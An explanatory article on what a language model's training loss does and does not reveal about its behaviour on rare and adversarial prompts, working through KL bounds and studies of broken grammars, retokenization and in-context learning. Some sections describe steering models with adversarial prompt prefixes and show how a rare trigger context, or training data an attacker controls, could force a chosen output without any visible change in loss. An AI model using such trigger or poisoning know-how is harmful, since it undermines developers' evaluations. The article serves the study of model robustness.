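# What a language model's training loss does and does not tell us about its behaviour on adversarial prompts

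## How language models are trained and scored

A language model is a computer program, now nearly always a large neural network, that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers (the parameters) so that it gives a higher probability to what actually came next. They track progress with the training loss, which is an average of how badly the model predicted each piece of that text. A lower loss means the model predicts that kind of text better. Chatbot users, however, write their own prompts, and some write them to elicit a particular output. How relevant the loss is to those prompts depends on exactly what it averages over.

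### Tokens and next-token prediction

Language models work on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into these units. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, that most English tokens correspond roughly to words, but their German example, the 12-word title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, comes to 27 tokens. A model's vocabulary, V, is the set of all tokens it can read and produce. Developers fix the vocabulary before training, and its size varies between models. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 32,000 tokens for Llama 2 (2023) and 201,088 for gpt-oss (2025). Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Solar Open Technical Report*, list 128,815 for DeepSeek-V3 and 196,608 for their own model. A larger vocabulary encodes the same text in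 fewer tokens but needs more parameters. Every vocabulary also contains very short pieces, down to single letters, so the tokenizer can encode any string as input, however odd, including words coined after training ended.

The tokens that precede the one to be predicted are the context. Given a context, the model returns a probability for every token in V. For "So long and thanks for", Jurafsky and Martin's illustration has "all" at 0.44 and "the" at 0.33. Multiplying such next-token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. Writing q for the model and w₁, w₂, … for the tokens, with a vertical bar for "given":

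q(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = q(w₁) × q(w₂ | w₁) × q(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × q(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with a very small model that looks only one word back, built from questions people asked a restaurant guide for Berkeley, California. The probability of the sentence "I want English food" is 0.25 (for "I" as the opening word) × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68 (for the sentence ending after "food"), or about 0.00003. These products shrink quickly as the text gets longer, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

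The restaurant model got its probabilities by counting how often one word followed another. Counting breaks down for longer contexts because nearly every long context is new. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, 29,066 of them distinct, which allows about 7 × 10¹⁷ possible four-word sequences, almost none of which he wrote. The gap is far larger for a modern model. A vocabulary the size of gpt-oss's allows about 10⁵³ different ten-token sequences, while a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3.1, can contain at most 1.5 × 10¹³ of them. The textbook's chapter *N-gram Language Models* explains that neural networks handle this by generalising. They represent similar contexts in similar ways, so evidence about one context informs predictions for another. The same parameters also produce a full set of probabilities for contexts that resemble nothing in the corpus,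 and those probabilities are based on generalisation alone.

### From scores to probabilities, and from probabilities to text

What the network computes directly is one number per token, its score or logit, which can be positive or negative. A function with the name softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. For a context x and a token w with score s(w):

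q(w | x) = e^s(w) / (sum of e^s(v) over all tokens v in V)

The table below applies this to a vocabulary of four words, using scores from Jurafsky and Martin. The last two columns show the effect of temperature, a number the program divides all scores by before applying the softmax.

| Token | Score | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
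| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | below 0.0001 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | below 0.0001 |

A power of e is never zero, however low the score, so every token has a probability above zero in every context, and so does every string of tokens. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, always turns "the" into a single token. The two-token spelling, "t" followed by "he", therefore cannot occur in the training data, yet the model assigns it some probability. Since every output is possible, the useful questions are how probable an output is and how it ranks against the alternatives.

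To produce text, a program picks a token, appends it to the context and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token, so the same context always produces the same text. Under sampling it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so in the example it picks "that" about eight times in a hundred. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature falls towards zero. Jurafsky and Martin write that greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Chat systems mostly sample, but researchers who study prompts often prefer greedy decoding because it removes chance from the experiment.

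The choice between sampling and greedy decoding matters for rare outputs. Suppose a token has probability 0.001. Sampling produces it about once in a thousand tries, and greedy decoding never does. If a change to the context makes it the most likely token, even with a probability of only 0.3, greedy decoding produces it every time.

### Loss, entropy and perplexity

During pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the software goes through the corpus position by position. At each one it gives the model the preceding tokens, looks up the probability that the model assigned to the token that really came next, and takes minus the logarithm of it. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of one half costs 1 bit (with logarithms to base 2), and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The average of these costs is the cross-entropy loss. Over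 T positions:

loss = −(1/T) × (sum over t of log q(wₜ₊₁ | w₁ … wₜ))

An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower this average, and the cycle repeats. The model always predicts from the preceding tokens in the corpus, even where it would have continued the text differently (this is called teacher forcing). The loss is therefore computed only on contexts from the training data.

Four other quantities help interpret the loss. Let p be the distribution of the training text, meaning the true probabilities with which its tokens follow one another.

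- Entropy, H(p), is the average of −log p(w) over tokens w drawn from p. It measures how unpredictable the text is in itself.
- Cross-entropy, H(p, q), is the average of −log q(w), again over tokens drawn from p. The training loss estimates it from a finite corpus.
- The KL divergence from p to q is the average of log(p(w)/q(w)) over tokens drawn from p. It equals H(p, q) − H(p), is never negative, and is zero only if q and p agree.
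- Perplexity is 2 to the power of the cross-entropy in bits. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 50 equally likely tokens.

The KL divergence cannot be negative, so even a perfect model's loss cannot fall below the entropy of the text. The amount by which the loss exceeds this entropy is called the excess loss, and it equals the KL divergence.

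We can compute all of these with a vocabulary of three tokens. Suppose that after "She ordered a glass of", the next token in the training text is "water" 70% of the time, "wine" 20% and "milk" 10%, while the model assigns them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Token | p | q | −log₂ p | −log₂ q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.515 | 1.000 |
| wine | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.322 | 1.737 |
| milk | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.322 | 2.322 |

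The entropy is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.157 bits. The cross-entropy loss uses the same weights with the last column: 0.7 × 1.000 + 0.2 × 1.737 + 0.1 × 2.322 = 1.280 bits. The difference, 0.123 bits, is both the KL divergence and the excess loss. The model's perplexity is 2 to the power of 1.280, or 2.43, compared with 2.23 for a perfect model and 3 for one that guessed uniformly. Both sums take their weights from p, so the model's error on "milk", whose probability it doubled, has a weight of only one tenth. The overall average likewise weights each context by how often it occurs.

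Nobody knows p for real text, so developers estimate the cross-entropy on text held out of training. They cannot calculate the excess loss, because the entropy of the language is also unknown. They can still compare two models on the same text, because the entropy is the same for both and cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. Jurafsky and Martin compared three simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. On another 1.5 million words from the newspaper, the perplexity was 962 for a model that ignored context, 170 for one that used the preceding word, and 109 for one that used the preceding two words.

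Such figures hold for the kind of text they were measured on. The textbook advises testing a model on text similar to what it will be used for, such as chemistry lectures if it will transcribe chemistry lectures. Simple word-counting models trained on Shakespeare are close to useless for predicting the *Wall Street Journal*, although both are in English. Large neural models trained on much of the web generalise far better to other kinds of text, but their loss is still measured on a particular body of text.

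After pretraining, developers train the model further to turn it from a predictor of web text into an assistant. In instruction tuning, they use the same cross-entropy loss on instructions paired with good responses, often tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, and count only the response tokens. In preference training, they show the model pairs of responses to a prompt and raise the probability of the one that people (or another model) preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a rule or a second model assigns each a reward, and the algorithm makes highly rewarded responses more probable. The objective changes from matching text to earning reward, but it is still an average over prompts that the developers chose. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), for example, takes all its reinforcement learning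 prompts from one set of mathematics problems. Developers also add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training examples, which widens the range of prompts, but the score is still an average over the examples included.

### Average case and worst case

If a house has twenty windows and nineteen are locked, someone who tries one window at random gets in one time in twenty, so by that measure the house is 95% secure. A burglar who checks all the windows first gets in every time. The success rates differ only because of how each person chooses a window.

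Computer scientists call the first kind of question average-case and the second worst-case. Suppose f(c) measures bad behaviour in context c, such as the probability of a harmful output. The average-case question is about the sum of p(c) × f(c) over all contexts, where p(c) is how often c occurs. The worst-case question is about the largest value of f(c) in any context that someone can supply. A context that almost never occurs in ordinary text adds almost nothing to the sum, but it may well have the largest value of f(c).

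An adversarial context is a context that someone chose in order to produce a particular output, instead of one drawn from ordinary text. It may be a polite request, a long story or a string of random-looking tokens, and the person who chose it may not mean harm. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, describe this using control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system with an input signal. A person adds a prompt u of k tokens to a given text x, usually in front of it in their work, to make the model continue with a target output y. They report that adding a few tokens can be enough to make some of the tokens that a model ranked least likely become the most likely.

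Neither p nor the loss contains any information about who writes u. Even if a developer measures the loss to several decimal places on trillions of tokens, there are about 10⁴⁰ times as many possible ten-token prompts as contexts in that measurement. The loss is still relevant, because a model that predicts ordinary text well has learned something that carries over to new contexts, and most prompts that people write resemble text that other people have written. But it is hard to say how much carries over when the person choosing the prompt is looking for prompts where it does not.

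## What a low average loss says about a single context

We can split the excess loss into one term for each context to see how much we can learn about a single context from the training loss. The calculations below use natural logarithms, so the loss is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

### The excess loss as a sum over contexts

Let p(c) be the share of positions in the training text at which the preceding tokens are exactly c, and p(w | c) the true probability that token w comes next. The loss averages over both:

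loss = sum over c of p(c) × [sum over w of p(w | c) × (−log q(w | c))]

Subtracting the loss of a perfect model, for which q equals p, leaves:

excess loss = sum over c of p(c) × KL(p(·|c) ‖ q(·|c))

The dot stands for all possible next tokens. Each KL divergence is the model's error at one context, and the excess loss is the average of these errors, weighted by how often each context occurs. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a fixed test text, with counts from that text in place of the true probabilities. Nothing in the sum links predictions after different contexts, so, as the researchers point out, a model can minimise each term independently of the others.

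The table shows an invented model with three groups of contexts.

| Contexts | Share of positions | Error at each (nats) | Contribution to excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0090 |
| Less common | 0.0999 | 0.05 | 0.0050 |
| Rare | 0.0001 | 5 | 0.0005 |

The excess loss is 0.0145 nats. Rare contexts account for about 3% of it, even though the error at each one is 500 times the error at a common context.

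Nobody can draw up such a table for a real model, because a test text shows only one next token after almost every long context. Suppose the text continues "She ordered a glass of" with "milk", and the model's loss on that word is 2.3 nats. If the true probability of "milk" is 0.1, a perfect model would have the same loss. If it is 0.9, nearly all of the loss is error. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) notes that we can't tell from the loss on a single word how much of it is error, and that finding out would mean asking people.

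### The bound for one context

Write ε for the excess loss. No term in the sum is negative, so no single term can be larger than the total. That gives p(c) × (error at c) ≤ ε, or:

error at c ≤ ε / p(c)

With an excess loss of 0.05 nats per token, the error is at most 0.5 nats at a context that occurs at one position in ten, and at most 50 nats at one that occurs at one position in a thousand. A model that gave all 201,088 tokens in gpt-oss's vocabulary the same probability would never have an error above 12.2 nats, and the bound is weaker than this for any context rarer than about one position in 244. Since a context is all the preceding text, almost every context beyond the first few tokens of a document is rarer than that.

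Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, faced the same problem when they asked how well a good language model must do on a classification task. If the task's texts make up a thousandth of the training distribution, the model could have an average error of 1000ε on them and none elsewhere. More generally, if no context is more than 1/γ times as frequent in the task as in training, the average error on the task is at most ε/γ. In the extreme case, an adversary always uses the same context c, and γ equals p(c). If a context never occurs in the training distribution, there is no bound, because the model's predictions for it don't affect the training loss.

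### The guarantee for most contexts

The average constrains contexts much more tightly as a group than individually. If the excess loss is 0.05 nats, at most 5% of contexts, weighted by frequency, can have an error above 1 nat, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.05. This is an instance of Markov's inequality, which states that a non-negative quantity with average m can exceed a positive threshold t in at most a fraction m/t of cases.

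By Pinsker's inequality, the gap in probability between p and q, for any token or set of tokens, is at most the square root of half the error in nats. This bound is uninformative from 2 nats upwards, where it reaches 1. For larger errors, *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which limits the gap to the square root of 1 − e^(−error). The last row of the table uses this second bound. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) covers both inequalities.

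| Error at a context (nats) | Share of positions that can exceed it, if ε = 0.05 | Largest gap in probability at that error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1% | 0.997 |

So at 95% of positions or more, no token's probability is off by more than 0.71. This bound is weak for any one position, but the largest error at each position, averaged over all positions, is at most 0.16.

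The limit is tighter for a token that almost never follows c. If the model gives such a token probability r, the tokens that do follow c share only 1 − r, so the error at c is at least about −ln(1 − r). That is 0.36 nats when r is 0.3 and 0.69 nats when r is 0.5. A model with an excess loss of 0.05 nats can therefore give such a token a probability of 0.5 at no more than 7.2% of positions.

These penalties are small because the average within each context is also weighted by p. Raising a token's probability from 10⁻⁸ to 0.1, a factor of ten million, adds only 0.105 nats to the loss in that context. *Fine-tuning of Language Models with Discriminator* (2018) pointed out that a model's probabilities for words that are very rare in a given context may therefore be wrong. It proposed adding the reverse KL divergence, from q to p, to the training objective. That term is weighted by the model's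 own probabilities, so the same error would add about 1.5 nats. It would still be averaged over contexts, though, so contexts that hardly ever occur would count for little.

The figure of 0.05 nats is only an illustration. A real model's excess is unknown, but it cannot be larger than the loss, as Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Coverage Principle*. This limit is loose, since a loss of 2 nats per token shows only that at most 40% of positions have an error above 5 nats. *The Coverage Principle* also proposes the coverage profile to describe the tail, which an average does not show.

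### A change that no test set could detect

Take any model q, a context c that has probability 10⁻³⁰, and any token t. Build a second model that is identical to q everywhere except after c. There it puts 0.99 of the probability on t and shares out the remaining 0.01 in the proportions that q used. Every token now has at least a hundredth of its former probability after c, so the cost at c rises by at most ln(100), or 4.6 nats. The loss rises by at most:

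ln(100) × 10⁻³⁰ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻³⁰ nats

The two models have exactly the same loss on any test text that does not contain c. The chance that c occurs in a text of 15 trillion tokens is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. But someone who knows c can make the second model output t 99% of the time.

The ln(100) step comes from research on image models. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) considered a mixture that draws from a good model 1% of the time and from a bad one, such as white noise, 99% of the time. Almost every image the mixture generates is noise, yet its log-likelihood is at most 4.61 nats per image lower than the good model's. Differences between models on images of 32 by 32 pixels can run into the thousands of nats. Likewise, a language model that mixed a good model with gibberish in the same proportions would write gibberish in 99 documents out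 of 100, but its loss would be at most 4.61 nats per document higher than the good model's, or 0.0046 nats per token in documents of 1,000 tokens.

Theis and colleagues also explain why such a mixture can still be useful. Given part of a real image, the mixture fills in the rest almost as well as the good model, because noise would hardly ever have produced that part. With text, the extra loss would fall almost entirely on the first few tokens of each document, after which the mixture would predict like the good model. It would do terribly on an empty prompt but very well in the middle of a document, and the loss would mostly reflect its predictions there.

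Nearly all long contexts have a probability of 10⁻³⁰ or lower. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, assume that the probability of a sentence shrinks exponentially with its length, at a rate set by the perplexity of the language. At a perplexity of 10 per token, an ordinary passage of 30 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. A low loss is as little evidence about the model's behaviour on that one passage as on a random-looking string. Ordinary passages are safer only because there are so many of them. A model that failed on a large share of them would fail at a large share of positions, and its loss would rise, but failing on just one would have no measurable effect. The exception can also cover many contexts. If all the contexts that contain some trigger phrase fill one position in a million, the same change after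 every one of them raises the loss by at most 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ nats.

Merrill and colleagues found the same problem in a setting with no adversary. They proved that, under certain assumptions about how people write, the probabilities of texts are enough to determine whether one sentence entails another. Their test depends on the probability that a writer would state the same sentence twice in a row. People rarely do this, so a model's estimate of that probability can be badly wrong with almost no effect on its KL divergence. They concluded that low perplexity is no evidence that the test would work on a real model.

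Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call a property of p ε-non-identifiable if some model within a KL divergence of ε from p lacks it. Their example is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start from an idealised text distribution known to have this ability. However small ε is, once the prompt contains enough examples, some model within ε of that distribution ranks the wrong answer first.

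### Rare tokens need rare contexts

Contexts with very low probability also matter because they are the ones where rare tokens can become likely. Suppose a text x occurs a billion times in a corpus, and the token y follows it ten times. If y follows x half the time when a passage u precedes x, then u precedes x at most 20 times, because otherwise y would have followed x more than ten times.

In general, the share of x's occurrences that have u before them and y after them cannot be larger than the share that have y after them:

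p(u | x) × p(y | u, x) ≤ p(y | x)

Here p(u | x) is the probability that u comes before x, and p(y | x) is the probability that y follows x, whatever comes before x. If adding u before x raises the probability of y from 10⁻⁸ to 0.5, then p(u | x) is at most 10⁻⁸ / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁸. The probability of the whole context, u followed by x, is even lower. Contexts in the training text that make rare tokens likely therefore have very little weight in the loss.

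This condition is easy to meet. At a perplexity of 10, eight tokens of ordinary text already have a probability below 2 × 10⁻⁸. Most eight-token passages don't make y more likely, though. The inequality limits how probable a successful prompt can be, but it doesn't establish whether one exists.

The same reasoning applies to text that a model generates. If a token rarely follows x in the model's output, then passages that would make the token likely to follow x rarely appear before x in that output, so reading samples is a poor way to find them. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that when a behaviour's probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n inputs almost always contains no case of it. The sample then looks the same whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. They argue that rare inputs still matter because an adversary can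 make them common.

### Correct and mistaken promotion

One reason a token can jump from near the bottom of the ranking to the top is that the model is predicting correctly. The word "zyzzyva", for example, is extremely rare in general, but in real text it usually follows a request to repeat it, so a model that ranks it first after such a request is right. If the word follows 90% of the time, a model that gave it a probability of 10⁻⁸ would have an error of at least 16 nats in that context.

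Suppose someone puts a string of unrelated tokens in front of "The capital of France is", and the model's top prediction changes from "Paris" to "zyzzyva". A person continuing that text would most likely still write "Paris", so the model has made a mistake.

The change in rank looks the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires the true probability of y after u and x, which does not exist if the context never occurs in the training distribution. Reizinger and colleagues make this point about zero-probability prompts, after which p is undefined but q still gives an answer. People then have to judge whether that answer is a mistake, based on what they think a sensible continuation would be.

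Training that reduces the excess loss tends to remove mistaken promotions, at least in contexts common enough to affect the average, and to strengthen correct ones. A model with no excess loss would match its training text, so it would still write "zyzzyva" on request. It would also continue a racist rant as its author would have, wherever such rants occur in that text.

### When x is the whole prompt

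Researchers who test a prompt u usually compare the model's prediction for x alone with its prediction for u followed by x. If a token's probability rises from 10⁻⁸ without u to 0.5 with it, the inequality above does not imply that the model gives u an extremely low probability, because a model that receives x alone processes it as the start of a document. Language models commonly mark the start explicitly. Wu and Hilton's test inputs all begin with a special beginning-of-sequence token, and Balasundaram and colleagues fill the positions before the first word with a start symbol.

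The p(y | x) in the inequality is an average over everything that can come before x, including nothing, when x starts a document. Few documents that open with "She ordered a glass of" continue with "kvass", a Russian drink made from bread, but the word is far more likely in the middle of a novel set in Moscow. Applying the inequality to a model would require averaging its predictions over every passage that could precede x, and there are far too many to do that.

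For the model, "x at the start" and "u, then x" are therefore two separate contexts, each with its own term in the excess loss. The rules of probability don't require the model's predictions in the two contexts to agree, so a token can rank last in one and first in the other.

### The objection from generalisation

The altered model, with its one exception at c, is a mathematical construction. A real network computes all its predictions with the same parameters, so training that changes its prediction after one context also changes its predictions after similar ones. One might therefore object that training would never produce such an isolated exception, and that a network that predicts well on trillions of ordinary contexts will also predict sensibly on unusual ones.

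A theorem supports part of this objection. A typical language model turns the context into a vector (a list of numbers) and computes each token's score from that vector and a vector for the token. Balasundaram and colleagues show that the KL divergence between the model's predictions after two contexts is at most 2L times the distance between the two context vectors, where L is the length of the longest token vector. The model therefore makes nearly the same predictions after two contexts if their vectors are close enough together.

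This limits what a prompt can do only if the prompt leaves the context vector close to where it was. Raising a token's probability from 10⁻⁸ to 0.5 changes the prediction by at least 8.5 nats, so by the theorem the prompt must move the vector by at least 4.3/L. An adversary can search for tokens that move it that far. A second result of theirs limits the movement when the words of the two contexts have similar vectors, but an adversary doesn't have to use such words.

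Saunshi and colleagues say the worst case would not arise if a model's errors were random and unrelated to the context. The average error on a small set of contexts would then be about the same as the overall average, and the factor 1/γ would nearly disappear. They suggest that errors may be spread fairly evenly in practice. That would help someone whose contexts were fixed in advance, such as the user of a film-review classifier, but it would help much less against an adversary, who can try many contexts and keep the one with the largest error.

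Real networks are far from arbitrary functions, as the objection says, but the loss alone guarantees only the bound ε/p(c). Two networks can have the same loss even if only one of them generalises well to strange prompts. Reizinger and colleagues have trained models that reach the same test loss but complete such prompts very differently. Any further assurance has to come from the model's inductive bias, meaning whatever in its architecture and training procedure selects one model among those that fit the data equally well. Generalisation can also spread a mistake, since a network that responds wrongly to one strange prompt will tend to respond the same way to others that it represents similarly.

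## Models with equal loss that behave differently

Statisticians call a property of a model identifiable if any two models that fit unlimited data equally well must agree on it. For example, if every observation depends only on the sum of two unknown numbers, enough data will determine the sum but not the individual numbers. A language model's behaviour after some prompts can be unidentifiable in the same way, and in that case a lower loss does not help determine how the model will respond to those prompts.

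Reizinger and colleagues apply this idea to language models. Older theory mostly asks whether a network that fits its training data will also predict new data of the same kind. Large language models generally do, so they propose starting from models whose test loss is already near its minimum and asking how those models can still differ. They describe three ways:

- Some contexts never occur in the training distribution.
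- Some contexts are possible but so rare that mistakes after them barely raise the loss.
- Two networks can compute the same function with different parameters, and may then diverge when someone trains them further.

### Prompts that break the grammar

Reizinger and colleagues tested the first case on an artificial language of a's and b's with two rules: each string has as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. Its strings include ab, aabb and aaabbb. The prompt aaab has to be completed with two more b's. The prompt abaa breaks the second rule, so its probability is zero. If a model adds bb to it and stops, the model has followed the first rule even though the prompt had already broken the second.

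A small transformer (the architecture of nearly all current language models) was trained on strings of up to 256 symbols, each a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. It was then given prompts of eight symbols. Only five of the 256 possible prompts can begin such a string, from eight a's down to four a's and four b's. Over 20 training runs with different random starting values, the model completed an average of 43.7% of the other 251 prompts so that the a's and b's were equal in number. The rate ranged from 33.9% to 62.9% across runs, and was zero for an untrained network.

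Two more models were trained on the same language plus some broken prompts with completions. In the helpful version, the completions made the symbol counts equal, and in the harmful version, they left one symbol too many. The extra training applied only to the completions, so it did not teach the models to produce broken prompts.

| Extra data | Loss on the language | Broken prompts completed with equal counts |
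|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Helpful | 0.0199 | 83% |
| Harmful | 0.0223 | 0% |

The losses differ slightly, and the model with the lowest loss also did best on broken prompts. This is not evidence that the loss measures performance on broken prompts, because the test strings contain none. The gap in loss between the ordinary and harmful models (0.0008) is also smaller than the typical variation between runs of the ordinary model (0.0011). Someone who controlled part of the training data could therefore choose what the model does after broken prompts, and the loss would not show it.

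Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, varied the architecture instead of the data. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the xLSTM and Mamba, three designs that read a text in order and carry forward a summary of what they have read. On the language of a's and b's, all four always produced equal numbers of each letter when the prompt fit the grammar.

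| Architecture | Test loss | Broken prompts completed with equal counts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 65.7% |
| xLSTM | 0.019 | 43.8% |
| LSTM | 0.019 | 37.6% |
| Mamba | 0.019 | 29.6% |

In this experiment, the model with the highest loss did best. A model that chose every symbol at random would score 15.4%. Mészáros and colleagues report the highest accuracy from each training run and count only completions that the model finished. This may be why their transformer scored higher than the one in the earlier experiment.

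Which model did better depended on the language. In another of the six languages, a block of b's comes first and then an even number of a's. After prompts that broke the grammar, the LSTM always kept the number of a's even, while the transformer did so 6.7% of the time. The LSTM's loss was 0.037 and the transformer's was 0.039. Even after prompts that fit the grammar, the transformer kept the number of a's even in only 15.8% of cases. A string is unlikely to end at any particular position, so ignoring whether the count is odd or even probably adds little to a model's loss. A model can therefore have a low average loss without having learned one of the language's rules, even within the training distribution.

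### Removing in-context learning at almost no cost

Few contexts are strictly impossible in real text, so the second case, very rare contexts, is closer to practice. Reizinger and colleagues' result on in-context learning, mentioned earlier, concerns this case. A typical in-context learning prompt is "Gandhi was Indian, Jefferson was American, Mozart was". They start from an idealised text distribution introduced by Xie and colleagues (2022), in which each document has a hidden concept, such as nationality, that governs how its tokens follow one another. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the most probable next token in this distribution is the right answer once the prompt contains enough examples.

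Reizinger and colleagues then build a second distribution that gives the wrong answer after n examples:

1. They copy the original distribution everywhere except at the point where an answer follows a prompt with n examples.
2. At that point they take the two most probable answers, with probabilities a₁ and a₂. They give the first (a₁ + a₂ − δ)/2 and the second (a₁ + a₂ + δ)/2, where δ is tiny. The total stays the same, but the second answer now ranks first.
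3. This little more than halves the probability of the right answer at worst, so the error at such a context is at most about ln 2, or 0.69 nats.
4. A text has the form of such a prompt only if a separator appears at regular intervals, n times in a row. Under the assumptions, each repetition has a probability of at most some number c below 1, so all n together have a probability of at most cⁿ.

Multiplying the last two results gives the KL divergence between the distributions over the whole text:

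KL divergence ≤ about 0.69 × cⁿ

If c is 0.5 and the prompt has 20 examples, this is 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ nats. With enough examples, the divergence falls below any given ε. Each such distribution fails only on prompts with one particular number of examples, but making the same change at every number from 20 upwards would at most double the divergence for 20 alone.

The model always gives the wrong answer under greedy decoding, but only sometimes under sampling. If the right answer starts with a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one with 0.05, both end up near 0.475, so sampling still gives the right answer almost half the time. Even moving nearly all the probability to the wrong answer would add almost nothing to the total loss.

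The proposition shows that such a model exists, but gives no reason to expect training to produce it. Reizinger and colleagues point out that even small transformers, whose loss is clearly above the minimum, learn from examples in the prompt. Real text also contains many lists, tables and quizzes, so this ability probably lowers loss more on real text than on the idealised distribution.

### Equal functions with different parameters

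The third case is an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2023), which Reizinger and colleagues cite, on transformers with the same size and pretraining loss. One of them was a smaller network embedded in a larger one without changing its function. After further training on a task, their accuracy differed by 10%.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can make nearly identical predictions with different internal representations. A model computes its scores from context vectors and token vectors. The proof rearranges one model's token vectors and moves the context vectors to match, which gives a second model with a different internal geometry. As the token vectors get longer, both models become nearly certain of the same tokens and the KL divergence between them approaches zero, but their context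 vectors remain as different as before. Two models with equal pretraining loss may therefore respond differently to the training that turns them into chatbots.

### The same text in different tokens

Broken strings of a's and b's are artificial, but real models can also receive inputs that never appear in pretraining, such as "the" spelled with two GPT-2 tokens. The split that a tokenizer produces is called canonical, and the number of other splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. These other splits make a cleaner test than broken strings because a text means the same however it is divided into tokens, whereas the right continuation of abaa is uncertain. The model should therefore respond to any split as it does to the canonical one.

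*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) measures how much a model's loss on a fixed continuation changes when one token in a sentence is split into two. It tests every such split in 20 sentences, 526 in all, on OLMo-2-7B, an open model, before any chat training. The median change was an increase of 0.11 nats, which lowers the continuation's probability by about 10%, but 39.2% of the splits lowered the loss. The largest increase, 4.02 nats, came from splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in "The river had carved a deep canyon over", and made the continuation 56 times less probable.

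It is hard to predict which splits do damage. The researchers fitted a statistical model using the identity of the sentence and seven features of each split, such as the rarity of the token and the position of the cut. The model explained only 21% of the variation. They also applied up to 20 random splits in succession to 16 of the sentences. The average loss rose with the number of splits in all 16, but each further split tended to do more damage than the last in nine sentences and less in four.

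### What is known about inductive bias

The typical result of a single split supports the objection that real networks behave sensibly on most inputs they have never seen. The loss on canonical text cannot be the reason, since it would be the same for a model that produced nonsense after every non-canonical split. Inductive bias must be part of the reason. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the early layers of a network learn to assemble the many word fragments in ordinary text into something close to the vector for the whole word.

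A common proposal is that networks tend to learn simple rules. Mészáros and colleagues formalise it with Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that averages the predictions of every explanation a computer program could express. Each explanation starts with a weight of 2 to the power of −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it, so simpler explanations start with more weight. The method then adjusts the weights according to how well each explanation fits the data. Normally the starting weights stop mattering once there is enough data. But after a prompt of probability zero, explanations that fit the data equally well can make different predictions, so the starting weights still matter however much data there is.

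No computer can run this method exactly, so it serves as an ideal for comparison. It fits the transformer trained on a's and b's well, because that model first learned the simpler rule, putting the a's before the b's, and only then learned to make the counts equal. It fits the even-number language less well. A very short program can check whether a count is even, yet the transformer failed at this, so simplicity seems to depend on the architecture.

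Some networks learn a rule in full from incomplete data. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers on a rule that outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and withheld one combination of inputs from all direct training. Changing any single input reverses the correct output, so the cases most similar to the missing one all have the opposite answer. Gray proves that methods which predict from similar examples must therefore get the missing case wrong. A two-layer transformer can get it right, and Gray confirmed by analysing its internal workings that it computed the rule exactly. This shows that such learning is possible, but not how often it happens in large models trained on text.

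*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave full-size models a list of rare letter pairs, presented them as building blocks of a new language, and asked for a story in that language. In four of five models, the output differed reliably from the output when the same pairs appeared without that instruction, which suggests that the models were following the stated rule. But in all five models, the mere presence of the pairs also affected the output.

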